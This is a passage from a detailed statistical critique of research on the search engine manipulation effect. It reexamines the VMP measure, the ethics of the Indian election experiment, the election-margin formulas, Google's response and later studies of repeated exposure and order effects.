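The researchers had recruited these voters as undecided, but many seem to have been close to a decision. Before the search, 58% chose Modi, 25% Kejriwal and 16% Gandhi. These choices alone are weak evidence, because the question required everyone to name a candidate, but the voters' other answers support the same conclusion.

Participants gave Modi an average of about 7.5 out of 10 for overall impression, compared with 5.8 for Gandhi. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their likelihood of voting for Modi at about +2.1 on average, and for Gandhi at about +0.1. The published standard errors imply that individual answers varied widely. From the averages and this spread, it follows that at least one participant in seven must have rated their likelihood of voting for Modi at 4 or 5, which means they had more or less decided.

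Zweig concluded that the sample may have included some undecided voters but could not be treated as a group of undecided voters. The votes cast after the search support this. Of the 1,422 participants who had first chosen someone other than the favoured candidate, only 133 (9.4%) switched to him.

This weakens the claim that the experiment measured the effect on undecided voters, but it does not show that the effect on such voters is small. If many participants had already decided, they diluted the result, and the rankings may have moved the rest by more than 10.6%. The researchers could have checked this by calculating the VMP separately for people who rated themselves about equally likely to vote for each of the three candidates. They did not report this breakdown in their paper, but they published the data needed to attempt one.

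### The ethics of an experiment on voters

The Australian experiments concerned an election that was already over, but in India Epstein and Robertson showed one-sided rankings to people who could still vote. They defended this briefly, writing that they had recruited too few people to affect the outcome, that the design favoured no candidate overall, and that participants faced no more than minimal risk. Everyone had given informed consent, and the review board of Epstein's institute had approved the experiment.

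There is a strong argument that the experiment did not change the election's outcome. Across all three groups, Gandhi finished with 20 more supporters than he started with, Kejriwal with 18 fewer and Modi with 2 fewer. These shifts should be compared with the margins in individual constituencies rather than the national total of more than 430 million votes, because Indians elect the Lok Sabha in 543 separate constituencies. Slough (2024), in *Making a Difference*, proposes that researchers calculate in advance the largest change an experiment could cause in each district and compare it with the expected margin there.

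Epstein and Robertson reported no calculation of this kind, but a rough one suggests that their experiment could have changed a result only in an extraordinarily close seat. Spread evenly, their participants would have numbered about four per constituency, where the average electorate was about 1.5 million. They also gave the problem more thought than most researchers. Of the 129 registered election experiments that Slough examined, only two had plans that discussed the possibility of changing the outcome.

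The defence is weaker for the participants. Using three rankings was fair to the candidates, but each voter saw only one, and 753 people saw only results favouring Modi. If the effect lasted until polling day, some participants may have voted differently because of the experiment. A temporary effect would make the experiment safer but the finding less important for elections.

Participants had agreed to take part, but telling them about the biased rankings beforehand would have spoiled the experiment. The American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in 2020, treats information intended to mislead as deception even when it is literally true, and it recommends considering whether researchers can debrief participants afterwards. The guidance came six years after the experiment, and Epstein is a psychologist, so it can be used to judge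 the work, but he and Robertson were not bound by it.

Part of the guidance supports them, because it makes an exception for laboratory experiments in which "voluntary and informed participation" changes people's opinions and, though this is unlikely, their later votes. The Indian experiment was similar, since volunteers used an imitation search engine and read real pages. Whether the exception applies depends on whether people who did not know about the bias were "informed".

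Approval by a review board does not settle the question. *Protecting the Community*, an article on the lessons of an experiment in a Montana election, argues that such boards concentrate on risks to individual subjects and generally leave out risks to people in the aggregate. APSA likewise holds that approval is not always sufficient and that researchers remain responsible for the ethics of their work. Epstein and Robertson reported approval only from the board of the California institute that employed them both, and they mentioned no review in India.

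The best argument for running the experiment is that researchers could not use a past election in a distant country to learn whether rankings influence voters who know the candidates and are living through a campaign. They could still have reduced the risk with little effort by telling participants, after they had given their final answers, that the search results were one-sided and offering them a balanced list. This would not have affected the data, but the paper describes no debriefing.

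## What the reported percentages mean in votes

In the online experiment with the Australian election, the favoured candidates made a net gain of 260 votes among the 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking. This raised their share of the vote by 18.6 percentage points, half the VMP of 37.1%. The VMP is not the percentage of voters who changed their minds. In India, the favoured candidates gained 77 votes among 2,150 participants, so the VMP was 10.6% but their share rose by 3.6 points.

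### Why VMP depends on the starting share

VMP divides the gain by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate. The percentage-point shift divides the same gain by everyone in the group. A simple rule connects the two:

percentage-point shift = VMP × starting share.

| Experiment | Net gain | Starting share | Shift in points | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1 | 15 of 68 | 45.6% | 22.1 | 48.4% |
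| San Diego 2 | 19 of 68 | 44.1% | 27.9 | 63.3% |
| San Diego 3 | 11 of 68 | 44.1% | 16.2 | 36.7% |
| United States online | 260 of 1,400 | 50.1% | 18.6 | 37.1% |
| India | 77 of 2,150 | 33.9% | 3.6 | 10.6% |

The VMP depends heavily on a candidate's starting share. Among 1,000 voters, gaining 50 supporters raises a candidate's share by 5 percentage points, but the VMP is 50% if the candidate started with 100 supporters and 10% if the candidate started with 500.

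This makes it risky to compare VMPs between elections with different numbers of candidates. The favoured candidates began with about half the votes in the Australian experiments but only a third in India. From the online experiment to the Indian one, the VMP fell by a factor of 3.5 and the percentage-point shift by a factor of 5.2. The effect on the Indian voters, who knew the candidates, was therefore even weaker relative to the online experiment than the two VMPs suggest.

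The conversion also works for the follow-up with a British election, although Epstein and colleagues gave the result mainly as a VMP of 39.0%. The width of the interval around that figure implies that about 390 of the 800 people in the bias groups started out favouring the candidate their ranking favoured. That would make the shift about 19 points, almost the same as in the Australian election.

### Comparison with a balanced list

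Reading about two politicians may change people's minds whatever the order of the results, so it is better to compare the bias groups with the control group. After the online search, 489 of the 700 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard, compared with 377 of 700 in the control group, a difference of 16.0 percentage points. Abbott got 472 votes in his group and 323 in the control group, a difference of 21.3 points. The average difference is 18.6 points, the same as the before-and-after figure.

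Most of the gap between 16.0 and 21.3 is due to chance, because the control group began with more Gillard voters than either bias group. Adjusting for this gives 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott. Even without the adjustment, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors.

One can also compare the two bias groups directly, without the control group. Gillard won 69.9% of the vote with the ranking that favoured her and 32.6% with the one that favoured Abbott. The gap of 37.3 points is the effect of replacing one extreme ranking with its opposite. Half the gap, 18.6 points, is the average effect of a biased ranking compared with a balanced list, with a 95% interval of about 16 to 21 points.

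The same comparison makes the San Diego results look less dramatic. Across the three laboratory experiments, Gillard won 71 of 102 votes (69.6%) when the ranking favoured her and 37 of 102 (36.3%) when it favoured Abbott. Half of that gap is 16.7 points, compared with a before-and-after gain of 22.1 points. The before-and-after figure is larger partly because the favoured candidates happened to start below half in all three experiments, and people who are nearly guessing tend to drift back towards an even split. The final votes were nearly the same in the laboratory and online, although the laboratory VMPs of 48.4% and 63.3% seem to show a stronger effect there.

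The Indian experiment had no control group. The nearest substitute is each candidate's change in the group whose ranking favoured him, minus his change in the other two groups. The difference is 4.7 points for both Gandhi and Kejriwal and 6.7 for Modi. These figures compare a favourable ranking with rankings that favoured a rival, so they probably overstate its advantage over a balanced one.

### Persuasion rates

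Economists who study the political influence of the media often use a persuasion rate. This is the share of people a message won over, among those who received it and would not otherwise have done what it urged. DellaVigna and Kaplan used the measure in their study of Fox News. When everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is

persuasion rate = (T − C) / (1 − C),

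where T is the share choosing the candidate in the treatment group and C is the share in the control group. When only some people receive the message, researchers also divide by the difference in exposure between the groups.

For Gillard, the rate is (489 − 377) / (700 − 377) = 112 / 323, or about 35%. For Abbott, it is (472 − 323) / (700 − 323) = 149 / 377, or about 40%. Of every 100 participants who would have chosen Abbott after a balanced search, about 35 chose Gillard when the ranking favoured her. This is a net figure, since the ranking may have led a few people to choose Abbott instead of Gillard.

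Epstein and Robertson wrote in the 2015 paper that the Fox News effect "is small compared with SEME", because the network had shifted only 0.4% to 0.7% of votes. But those percentages cover all voters in the places the network reached, including people who never watched it, while everyone in the experiments used the search engine. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured the audience. By the same measure, the online experiment is still above that range, though by much less than comparing 37.1% with 0.7% would suggest. The outcomes also differ, since Fox News moved actual votes in an American presidential election, while the experiment moved participants' stated choices between two candidates they didn't know, recorded minutes after the search.

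In the India experiment, 1,422 participants first chose someone other than the favoured candidate. That candidate's net gain was 77 people, or 5.4% of the 1,422. This is a rough persuasion rate because it uses participants' own first answers in place of a control group. It is near the bottom of the range of persuasion rates for Fox News.

### Zweig's objections to VMP

Zweig concluded that the 2015 results were "strongly exaggerated". Her main argument was that VMP adds together two opposite manipulations. A company that wanted to influence an election would favour one candidate, so she saw no sense in adding the votes Gillard gained in one group to the votes Abbott gained in another.

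This objection is weaker than it appears when there are two candidates, because VMP adds both candidates' gains in the numerator and both groups of initial supporters in the denominator. In the online experiment, Gillard's support grew by 54.3% in her group (172 votes added to 317) and Abbott's by 22.9% in his (88 added to 384). The VMP of 37.1% is a weighted average of these two figures, so pooling the groups did not double the percentage.

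Zweig was nonetheless right that the figure is about twice the share of people who moved. Suppose N voters divide evenly between two candidates and a ranking leads n of them to switch from one to the other. Each switch changes the lead by two votes, because one candidate gains a vote and the other loses one. The lead is then 2n votes, or 2n/N as a share of the vote. The VMP is n divided by N/2, which is also 2n/N. In an even race between two candidates, VMP therefore equals the change in the winning margin, the figure needed to judge whether rankings could overturn a result. This is why Epstein and Robertson could use VMP in their formula for the largest margin that rankings might control.

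Zweig's complaint about the control group was fair, but using that group does not support her view of the result. The uneven online shifts she noted, 25% of the Gillard group and 13% of the Abbott group, become the 18.3 and 18.9 points calculated above once the control group's drift towards Gillard is removed. The same correction reduces the imbalance in San Diego, where Gillard's gain over the three experiments falls from 30 votes to 25 and Abbott's rises from 15 to 20.

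Zweig's objection is stronger for three candidates. She imagined three groups of 600 people each, in which every candidate starts with 200 votes. In each group, the favoured candidate rises to 420 votes and the other two fall to 90 each. Across the three groups, the favoured candidates gain 660 votes on a starting total of 600, so the VMP is 110%. It therefore can't be the percentage of voters swayed.

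She blamed the addition, which she thought could count people who waver among all three candidates more than once. But her example gives the same result without any addition, because a single candidate who rises from 200 votes to 420 gains 110%. A percentage increase passes 100% whenever support more than doubles, and a candidate who starts with a third of the vote can more than double it. VMP then no longer has a useful meaning for the election as a whole. In her example, the favoured candidate gains 36.7 percentage points and ends with a lead of 55 points, but a reader could not work out either number from "110%" without knowing the starting shares.

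The actual data show the same problem. In a close race between two candidates, the growth in support, the change in the lead and the share of the rival's supporters won over are all about equal, but in India they differed.

| Measure | United States online | India |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the favoured candidates' support (VMP) | 37.1% | 10.6% |
| Rivals' initial supporters won over, net | 37.2% | 5.4% |
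| Change in the lead over the main rival | 37.1 points | 4.8 to 7.2 points |
| Change in the share of all participants | 18.6 points | 3.6 points |

Zweig preferred the last of these measures. She divided each candidate's gain by the size of his group and concluded that rankings could shift 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. Her arithmetic is correct, and her figure is the clearest short description of the Indian result. It may understate the effect on undecided voters, because many participants, as she herself argued, seem to have been close to a decision. It also describes only the people in the experiment, who had all just used the search engine, while many voters in a real election would not have.

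### What later papers did with the wording

Zweig was also right about how the 2015 paper describes VMP. In the results, Epstein and Robertson correctly define it as a percentage increase, but in the discussion they call it "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed by SEME". If that were true of the online experiment, rankings would have swayed about 519 of the 1,400 people, twice the actual net gain in votes.

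Later work from Epstein's institute still uses both descriptions. Epstein and Li define their measure as a percentage increase, then report "shifts in preferences" of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. The 25.0% is a rise from 124 to 155 people out of 246, or 12.6 percentage points. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* defines VMP as a shift in "the proportion of people" voting for the favoured candidate, which is a percentage-point shift, but reports the percentage increase. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* describes the 2015 finding as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters".

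The British follow-up came closer to the reporting Zweig wanted, whether or not her critique prompted it. Epstein and colleagues plotted the VMP for each candidate separately, next to the change in the neutral group. They also reported how many people moved towards the favoured candidate and how many moved away, as a share of each group, and called this a useful addition to VMP, which they kept as the main result. The ranking favouring Ed Miliband, the Labour candidate, had more effect than the one favouring David Cameron. Epstein and colleagues suggested that their liberal-leaning sample may have favoured Miliband, or that the pages favouring Cameron may have been less persuasive.

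Other researchers have cited the critique without recalculating the effect. In *Intertemporal Connections Between Query Suggestions and Search Engine Results*, a study of German political searches, Bonart and Schaer (2018) mention in one sentence that the 2015 paper has drawn criticism for "exaggerated effect sizes", and refer to Zweig. The totals in the 2015 paper are enough to settle most of the dispute about VMP, but they don't show how many people in the online experiment switched in each direction to produce the net gain of 260. The individual records, which Epstein and Robertson published, could show this.

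### Where the 80% figure comes from

The 2015 research reported that rankings can shift preferences by 80% in some groups. That number comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, who had a VMP of 80.0%, with a published interval from 62.5% to 97.5%. Zweig mistakenly wrote that it came from India.

Judging from the width of that interval, only about 20 moderate Republicans initially chose the candidate their ranking favoured. A VMP of 80% means that this number rose to 36, a gain of 16 votes. At the whole sample's rate, the gain would have been about 7, so the headline figure depends on roughly nine people. Epstein and Robertson listed only groups of at least 50. If 50 or more moderate Republicans saw a biased ranking, the 16-vote gain was a shift of at most 32 percentage points.

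The highest VMP in India, 72.7%, came from unemployed men in Kerala and is an even clearer example of how a small base can inflate a percentage. By the same reasoning, the favoured candidates went from 11 votes to 19 in this group. The group had at least 50 members, so the shift was at most 16 percentage points.

Besides the small numbers, the results have a multiple-comparisons problem, because the researchers looked at many groups and then reported the most extreme ones. A 95% interval misses the true value about one time in 20, so someone who checks 20 independent groups has a 64% chance of at least one miss, even if the ranking affects every group equally. There were far more than 20 possible groups. Five party labels and four political leanings already make 20 combinations, and the researchers also divided people by sex, age, income, race and state. The largest result in such a search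 will usually overstate the true effect, because luck is part of what made it the largest.

Zweig compared the procedure to throwing a fair die until eight sixes turn up in ten throws. This overstates the problem a little, because the sample as a whole showed a real effect, and Republicans in general also shifted more than average. But she was right that the 80% could easily be much higher than the true figure for moderate Republicans.

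The published interval does little to guard against this because it is too narrow, for the same reason as the paper's other intervals. At least 16 people must have switched to the favoured candidate, and an interval based on those switches would run from about 50% to 110%. The standard correction for just the 20 groups that the paper lists for this experiment would widen it enough to include 37.1%, the VMP for all participants. The data therefore do not clearly show that moderate Republicans differed from the other participants.

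Some other groups in the list also look like products of chance. People from North Carolina had a VMP of 66.7% and people from Texas 22.9%, and there is no obvious reason why search rankings should be nearly three times as persuasive in one state as in the other. Women who called themselves conservative were among the ten most affected groups in the American experiment, with a VMP of 54.7%, but had the lowest VMP of any group listed in the Indian one. The word "conservative" may mean different things in the two countries, but the American list would still have been a poor guide for a company choosing whom to target in India.

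Epstein and Robertson warned that their groups were overlapping, somewhat arbitrary and "by no means definitive". They also wrote that knowing such differences would have "enormous practical value" to someone manipulating an election. To find out whether the differences were real, they would have needed to name the vulnerable groups in advance and test them on new participants. Epstein left the warning out of his Senate testimony. He said that large studies had found shifts of 60% to 80% in some groups and that "some people are especially trusting of search results". A paper he attached to the testimony describes the same result as "vote margins as high as 80%". That description would be fair if moderate Republicans had started out evenly divided, because their vote would then have gone from 50–50 to 90–10. The 2015 paper does not report how they were divided.

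## From a shift in an experiment to the outcome of an election

An election also depends on people who decided long ago and people who never look up the candidates. Epstein and Robertson therefore devised a formula that uses the shift among searchers to calculate W, the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn.

### The formula for two candidates

Take an electorate of T voters. A share i of them use the internet, a share u of those are undecided, and a share p of the undecided already lean towards the candidate the search engine will favour. VMP is the growth in that last group, so the ranking brings the candidate

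n = T × i × u × p × VMP

extra votes. With two candidates, each of these votes comes from the rival, so the lead changes by 2n. As a share of the electorate, that is

W = 2 × i × u × p × VMP.

Epstein and Robertson assumed that undecided voters start out evenly divided, which makes p one half and leaves

W = i × u × VMP.

In Epstein and Robertson's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the VMP is 25%, so W = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2%. In an electorate of one million, 80,000 people are online and undecided, and 40,000 of them lean each way. The ranking increases the favoured candidate's 40,000 by a quarter, so the split becomes 50,000 to 30,000. That 20,000-vote lead would cancel out a deficit of 2% among everyone else.

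The 25% is close to the 24.5% that the researchers obtained for India by leaving out people who had shifted away from the candidate the rankings favored. With the 10.6% they measured across all Indian participants, W falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.106, or about 0.85%.

Epstein and Robertson introduced the formula by mistakenly describing VMP as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. The formula is correct, but a reader who trusted the description would think that 20,000 people had changed sides instead of 10,000, and would calculate a margin of 4% instead of 2%.

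T also counts eligible voters, whereas winning margins are shares of the votes cast. If undecided people are less likely than others to vote, the controllable margin is smaller than the formula gives.

### The error for three candidates

Epstein and Robertson wrote that W in a three-candidate race lies between 75% and 100% of its value in a two-candidate race. The upper figure applies when one of the losing candidates has no support, which makes it a two-way race. For the lower figure, they assumed that voters divide evenly among the three and that the favoured candidate takes votes equally from both rivals. The favoured candidate then gains n and each rival loses n/2, so the lead changes by 1.5n.

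That step is correct, but they went on to use a starting share of one half, which is impossible in an even three-way race. Their derivation gives the candidates T/2 + n, T/2 − n/2 and T/2 − n/2 votes, which add up to one and a half times the electorate. With the correct share of one third,

W = 1.5 × i × u × 1/3 × VMP = 0.5 × i × u × VMP.

The lower figure is therefore 50% of the two-candidate value, which cuts W for the Indian VMP from 0.85% to 0.42%. Calculating directly from the Indian votes gives a similar result. The favoured candidate's lead over his main rival changed by 4.8 to 7.2 percentage points among participants, and 8% of that is 0.4% to 0.6% of the electorate.

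### The claim about a quarter of national elections

Epstein and Robertson wrote that nearly 25% of national elections worldwide have margins under 3%, and that SEME could therefore "conceivably impact a substantial number" of them. They did not list the elections, though in a footnote they credited a European database for some of the data. In the article for general readers that Transcend Media Service reposted, Epstein went further, writing that Google had the power "right now" to flip more than 25% of the world's national elections.

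This claim requires a W of at least 3%. If 8% of the electorate are online and undecided, the VMP must be 37.5%, slightly more than the online experiment produced with two unfamiliar foreign politicians. Epstein and Robertson also worked through a more cautious case, with 60% of voters online, 10% of them undecided and a VMP of 20%, which gave a W of 1.2%. At the Indian VMP and with 8% of voters in play, W is 0.85%. If close results are spread evenly between 0 and 3%, only about 7% of national elections have margins smaller than that.

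They pointed out that 1.2% was five times the margin in the 2010 Australian election, which they put at 0.24%. But that was a margin in the national vote, and neither side won a majority of seats. Gillard stayed in office because independent members of parliament supported her. In many countries, a national margin is a poor guide to how many votes would have changed the government.

The same article describes Barack Obama's 3.9% margin in 2012 as "well within Google's control". According to the 2015 paper, 84% of registered American voters used the internet in 2012. If a tenth of them had been undecided, closing the gap would have required a VMP of 46%, and even then the result would have depended on individual states.

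Epstein also suggested that Google might have decided the Indian election. Searches for Modi had exceeded those for his rivals by more than 25% on 61 consecutive days, and Epstein thought high rankings could easily have generated the extra searches. However, people type a name before they see any ranking, so interest in the front-runner is a simpler explanation. India had 213 million internet users in 2013 and more than 800 million eligible voters. Even if every user had been an undecided voter, a VMP of 10.6% would give a W of less than 3%. Modi's party finished about 12 points ahead of Congress in the national vote, although some constituencies were much closer.

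A year later, Epstein (2016) wrote in *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* that Google "has already been determining" the outcomes of upwards of 25% of national elections. The formula cannot support this claim about what has already happened. A biased ranking changes the winner only when it favours the candidate who would otherwise have lost. If a company's preferences had nothing to do with who was ahead, it could bias search results in every close election and change the winner in only about half of them.

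An estimate for a real election later used this formula. In 2019 President Trump cited research by Epstein's group as showing that Google had moved millions of votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. According to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump’s New Voter Fraud Claim*, the numbers came from a sample of 95 voters and a formula based on the 2015 research. Such a calculation estimates how many votes would have moved if all its assumptions were true, but it does not detect whether any did.

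### Google's reply

Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, responded in *Politico* in August 2015 with an article titled "A Flawed Elections Conspiracy Theory". *What if Google Chose Your Next President For You?* (Machecourt, 2015) reported that he saw no truth in the idea that Google could work secretly to influence elections. He wrote that the company had "never ever re-ranked search results on any topic" to manipulate users' feelings, and that doing so would undermine their trust. He also referred readers to criticism in the *Guardian* of what Epstein had said about India. Communications of the ACM quoted another passage, in which Singhal said Google made no ranking adjustments specific to elections or candidates.

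Singhal's statement was more specific than Google's earlier standard comment about providing relevant answers, which Epstein had reasonably called meaningless, since a relevant list can still favour someone. But Singhal mostly answered a charge about Google's conduct, while the experiments concerned what a ranking could do. His statement doesn't rule out that an algorithm with no special rule for elections could still put pages supporting one candidate on top. The two sides were closer on conduct than the headlines suggested, because Epstein told the same magazine there was no evidence that any search company had tried to manipulate election results.

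### How many undecided voters search

The formula counts undecided voters who have internet access, but it has no term for whether they look up the candidates. Everyone in the experiments did so because the researchers had asked them to.

Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that relatively few voters had actively sought information about candidates in the past. They expected this to change, and cited a survey in which 73% of online adults had used the internet for some campaign-related purpose in 2010, though that covers much more than searching. More directly, 52.3% of their own participants in San Diego, 71.7% in India and 86.0% in the American online experiment said they had at some time used a search engine to learn about political candidates. The online figure is probably higher than it would be for the general public, since those participants reported about 15 searches a day, compared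 with about 8 in San Diego.

People who have searched for a candidate before may also not do so during this campaign, for this office, while still undecided. If half the undecided voters do, every value of W halves, and the 0.85% becomes 0.42%. The true share may be even lower, because people still undecided late in a campaign may be those who follow politics least.

### Whether they all see the same slant

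The researchers gave each participant in a bias group a list sorted almost entirely in one candidate's favour, whereas real voters type their own queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found across 21 studies that people's existing beliefs influence the terms they search for. Together with the narrow range of results that search algorithms return, this can limit how far a search changes their minds. Someone who looks up a candidate's scandals and someone who looks up their health plan will see different pages, so a company would have to bias the results for many queries to give both the same slant. Leung and Urminsky's finding matters less for people with no leaning, whom the formula is meant to describe.

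Epstein and Robertson thought a company could overcome this with personal data. It could identify undecided voters and show biased rankings only to them, so regulators would see a balanced list. This is technically plausible, but it makes the company's task harder, because it must work out who is undecided as well as what to show them.

Epstein and Robertson also thought that unplanned bias could reinforce itself, because popular pages rise in the rankings and high rankings win supporters. In their 365-step simulation, support for a candidate climbs much faster than it would through either process alone. The feedback term in their equation can raise support but never lower it, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. They called the model "highly conjectural" and said it could not be verified at that point. Audits can address the separate question of whether real search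 results favour a candidate.

### Voters who know the candidates

In a national election, most voters have at least heard of the main candidates, so the VMP of 37.1% from the Australian election is the wrong number for the formula. The 10.6% from India is a better choice, and an American experiment from 2016 supports it.

*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, *PLOS ONE*, 2025) reports data that Epstein's group collected on 9 and 10 May 2016, when Trump and Clinton were heading for their parties' nominations. The group recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, excluded anyone who had already decided how to vote, and analysed 528 people. Participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. Among those who searched once, the VMP was 11.5%.

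The two experiments produced nearly the same VMP for familiar politicians, despite using different candidates in different countries. But the American experiment had only two candidates, so a similar VMP meant a larger gain in vote share. The published test statistics imply that support for the favoured candidates rose from 96 to 107 among the 176 people in the single-search bias groups, a gain of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 3.6 in India. The American gain was a third of the shift in the Australian online experiment, and it came from lists with no mask, which put every favourable page first.

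### Repeated searches

Biased rankings may have a larger effect over a campaign than in a single search of a few minutes. Epstein and Robertson argued in 2015 that voters might see such rankings hundreds of times, and speculated that this would strengthen voters' preferences, as repeated advertising strengthens brand preferences. The 2016 experiment tested part of this idea.

Epstein and colleagues assigned half the participants to search once and half to search three times. Within each half, they randomly gave people a list favouring Trump, a list favouring Clinton, or a balanced one, and those who searched three times got the same bias each time. Each search lasted up to 15 minutes and offered 30 results from a pool of 60. The second list had 20 new results and 10 from the first, and the third had 10 new results and 20 repeated from the earlier lists. Participants stated their preferences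 before the first search and after each search.

| Point in the experiment | Supporters of the favoured candidate, out of 176 | VMP | Total shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before searching | 84 | – | – |
| After one search | 96 | 14.3% | 6.8 |
| After two searches | 101 | 20.2% | 9.7 |
| After three searches | 103 | 22.6% | 10.8 |

The numbers of supporters here are calculated from the VMPs in the paper and the test results. The favoured candidate gained 12 supporters after the first search, 5 more after the second and 2 more after the third. The average answer on the 11-point scale followed the same pattern, moving 0.40 points towards the favoured candidate after one search, 0.58 after two and 0.60 after three. That increase was statistically significant. Repetition seems to add something, but in this experiment little of that benefit was left by the third search, and the results don't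 suggest that a hundred searches would have a hundred times the effect of one.

Epstein and colleagues also compared the two halves of the sample and found a significantly larger VMP in the group that searched three times than in the group that searched once. Their test wrongly treated each VMP as a share of 176 people. The net gains were 19 out of 176 people after three searches and 11 out of 176 after one, and chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five.

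The researchers filled in the search box for participants with a neutral query, which they acknowledged might have made people trust the results more than usual. They did not preregister their methods. In the bias groups, 26.4% of participants appeared to notice the bias.

The paper's two other experiments, which imitated Twitter and Amazon's Alexa, produced much larger VMPs, rising to 69.1% and 98.6% after three exposures. Both used Australian politicians whom the American participants did not know. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a companion study from the same group, exposed people to similar bias on one imitation platform after another. It reports that support for the favoured candidate was 42.4% above its original level after the first platform, 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. The group calls these effects additive, but here too each platform added less than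 the one before.

### Whether the shift lasts until the vote

Participants in all these experiments answered the questions again as soon as they finished searching. In 2015 Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that they could not rule out "only a transient effect", and noted that laboratory changes in attitude sometimes last just hours. The 2016 experiment did not resolve this question because its three searches came one after another. Epstein and colleagues called this limitation especially important and wrote that their findings did not show how long the effects would last. Contacting the participants again a week later would have been a simple way to find out.

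How long the effect lasts also affects which value of u belongs in the formula. The example counts people who were undecided "at some point". Many voters are undecided months before an election, but influencing them then matters only if the effect lasts until they vote or the search engine keeps renewing it. In the last few days a short-lived effect would be enough, but fewer people are still undecided. If that share were 3% instead of 10%, the Indian VMP would give a W of about 0.25%. A calculation that combines the large early share with an effect measured after five minutes assumes that the effect lasts, or is renewed, until the election.

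### Rival influences

The Indian participants had already seen months of campaigning before they searched, and the ranking still shifted the preferences of some of them. The experiment did not account for what they would hear afterwards.

Other influences do not automatically cancel the effect of a biased ranking. If television, friends and leaflets push undecided voters equally in both directions, the ranking still moves them, on balance, toward the candidate it favours. The effect could weaken if voters later come across the facts that the ranking had pushed down the list and return to the choice they would have made anyway. It could also weaken if the losing campaign sees its support among undecided voters slipping in the polls and spends more on winning them back, even without knowing the cause.

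DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News had a smaller effect in more competitive television markets. Epstein and Robertson noted this finding, which fits their argument about Google's dominance of search, although voters still have other sources of political news.

### Fox News and campaign persuasion

Using W, the effect of search rankings can be compared with the Fox News effect, which was 0.4% to 0.7% of all votes. Since W measures the change in the lead, half of it is the share of votes that change sides.

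| Estimate | Share of all votes moved | Change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Example in the 2015 paper (VMP 25%) | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
| India (VMP 10.6%), as if for two candidates | 0.42% | 0.85 points |
| United States 2016, one search (VMP 11.5%) | 0.46% | 0.9 points |
| United States 2016, three searches (VMP 22.6%) | 0.9% | 1.8 points |
| Fox News, 2000 | 0.4% to 0.7% | 0.8 to 1.4 points |

The search figures all assume that 8% of the electorate are online and undecided, that all of them search and see a heavily biased list, and that the effect lasts. Even with these assumptions, the estimates based on one search for familiar candidates are at the bottom of the Fox News range. DellaVigna and Kaplan needed none of these assumptions because they worked from election returns. Still, a shift of this size was more than enough to decide Florida in 2000, and it would matter in any race that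 close.

Experiments on campaigning also give reason for caution. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail, calls and advertising in the United States. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found an average effect on vote choice of less than one percentage point.

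Biased rankings might well be more persuasive than advertisements. People choose to search, they read several pages instead of watching one short film, and they may not see the list as an attempt to persuade them. The 6-point shift in the 2016 search experiment was larger than the advertisements' effect, but part of the gap must come from the samples, because Epstein's group had excluded people who had already decided.

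Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in some circumstances, such as when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately. When researchers went back to those voters later, most of the effect had faded. The search experiments measured only the immediate effect.

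## Why the order of results changes opinions: tests on other topics

The 2015 experiments did not establish why reordering the same pages changes people's preferences. In the imaginary race for mayor between Hart and Lowe, a voter might prefer Hart after seeing the list topped by the editorial endorsing Hart. She may have read pages on both sides but given more weight to the higher ones because she trusts search engines to put the best pages first (an order effect). Or she may have opened only the top two pages, both of which favoured Hart, and been persuaded by what she read (an exposure effect). In that case, the ranking influenced her only by affecting which pages she read.

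In a follow-up study using a British election, Epstein and colleagues wrote that the effect of search rankings on opinion works "largely through order effects". In a conference paper, Epstein and Robertson (2016) credited both order effects and the habit of picking high-ranked results. But the 2015 lists could not separate these explanations because, without a mask, all six results on the first page favoured the same candidate. Voters would have shifted towards that candidate whether they trusted high positions or simply read the first page.

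### Five results for each side

In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), Draws, Tintarev and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order by showing every participant ten results on a single page, five for each side of a question. The researchers worked at two Dutch universities and IBM and had no connection to Epstein's institute. They preregistered the study, making their hypotheses and planned analysis public before collecting data.

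The researchers wanted topics on which most people had mild opinions, so they surveyed 100 people about 18 controversies and kept five: whether social networking sites are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether mobile phone radiation is safe, whether to ban bottled water, and whether obesity is a disease. They analysed results from 364 participants who had a neutral or mild view on the topic they researched. This requirement made the group sizes very uneven, with 209 people researching obesity and only nine researching zoos.

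Participants rated their view on a seven-point scale, spent at least two minutes with the results, and rated it again. Some saw a list with little bias that mixed the two sides well, some saw an extreme list that put all five pages for one side above all five for the other, and some saw a moderate version in between. Half the lists favoured one side and half favoured the other.

After searching, 70% of participants had changed their opinion by at least one point. But the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of bias (p = 0.19). A Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by a factor of about 8.6. Draws and colleagues concluded that order effects may not cause SEME.

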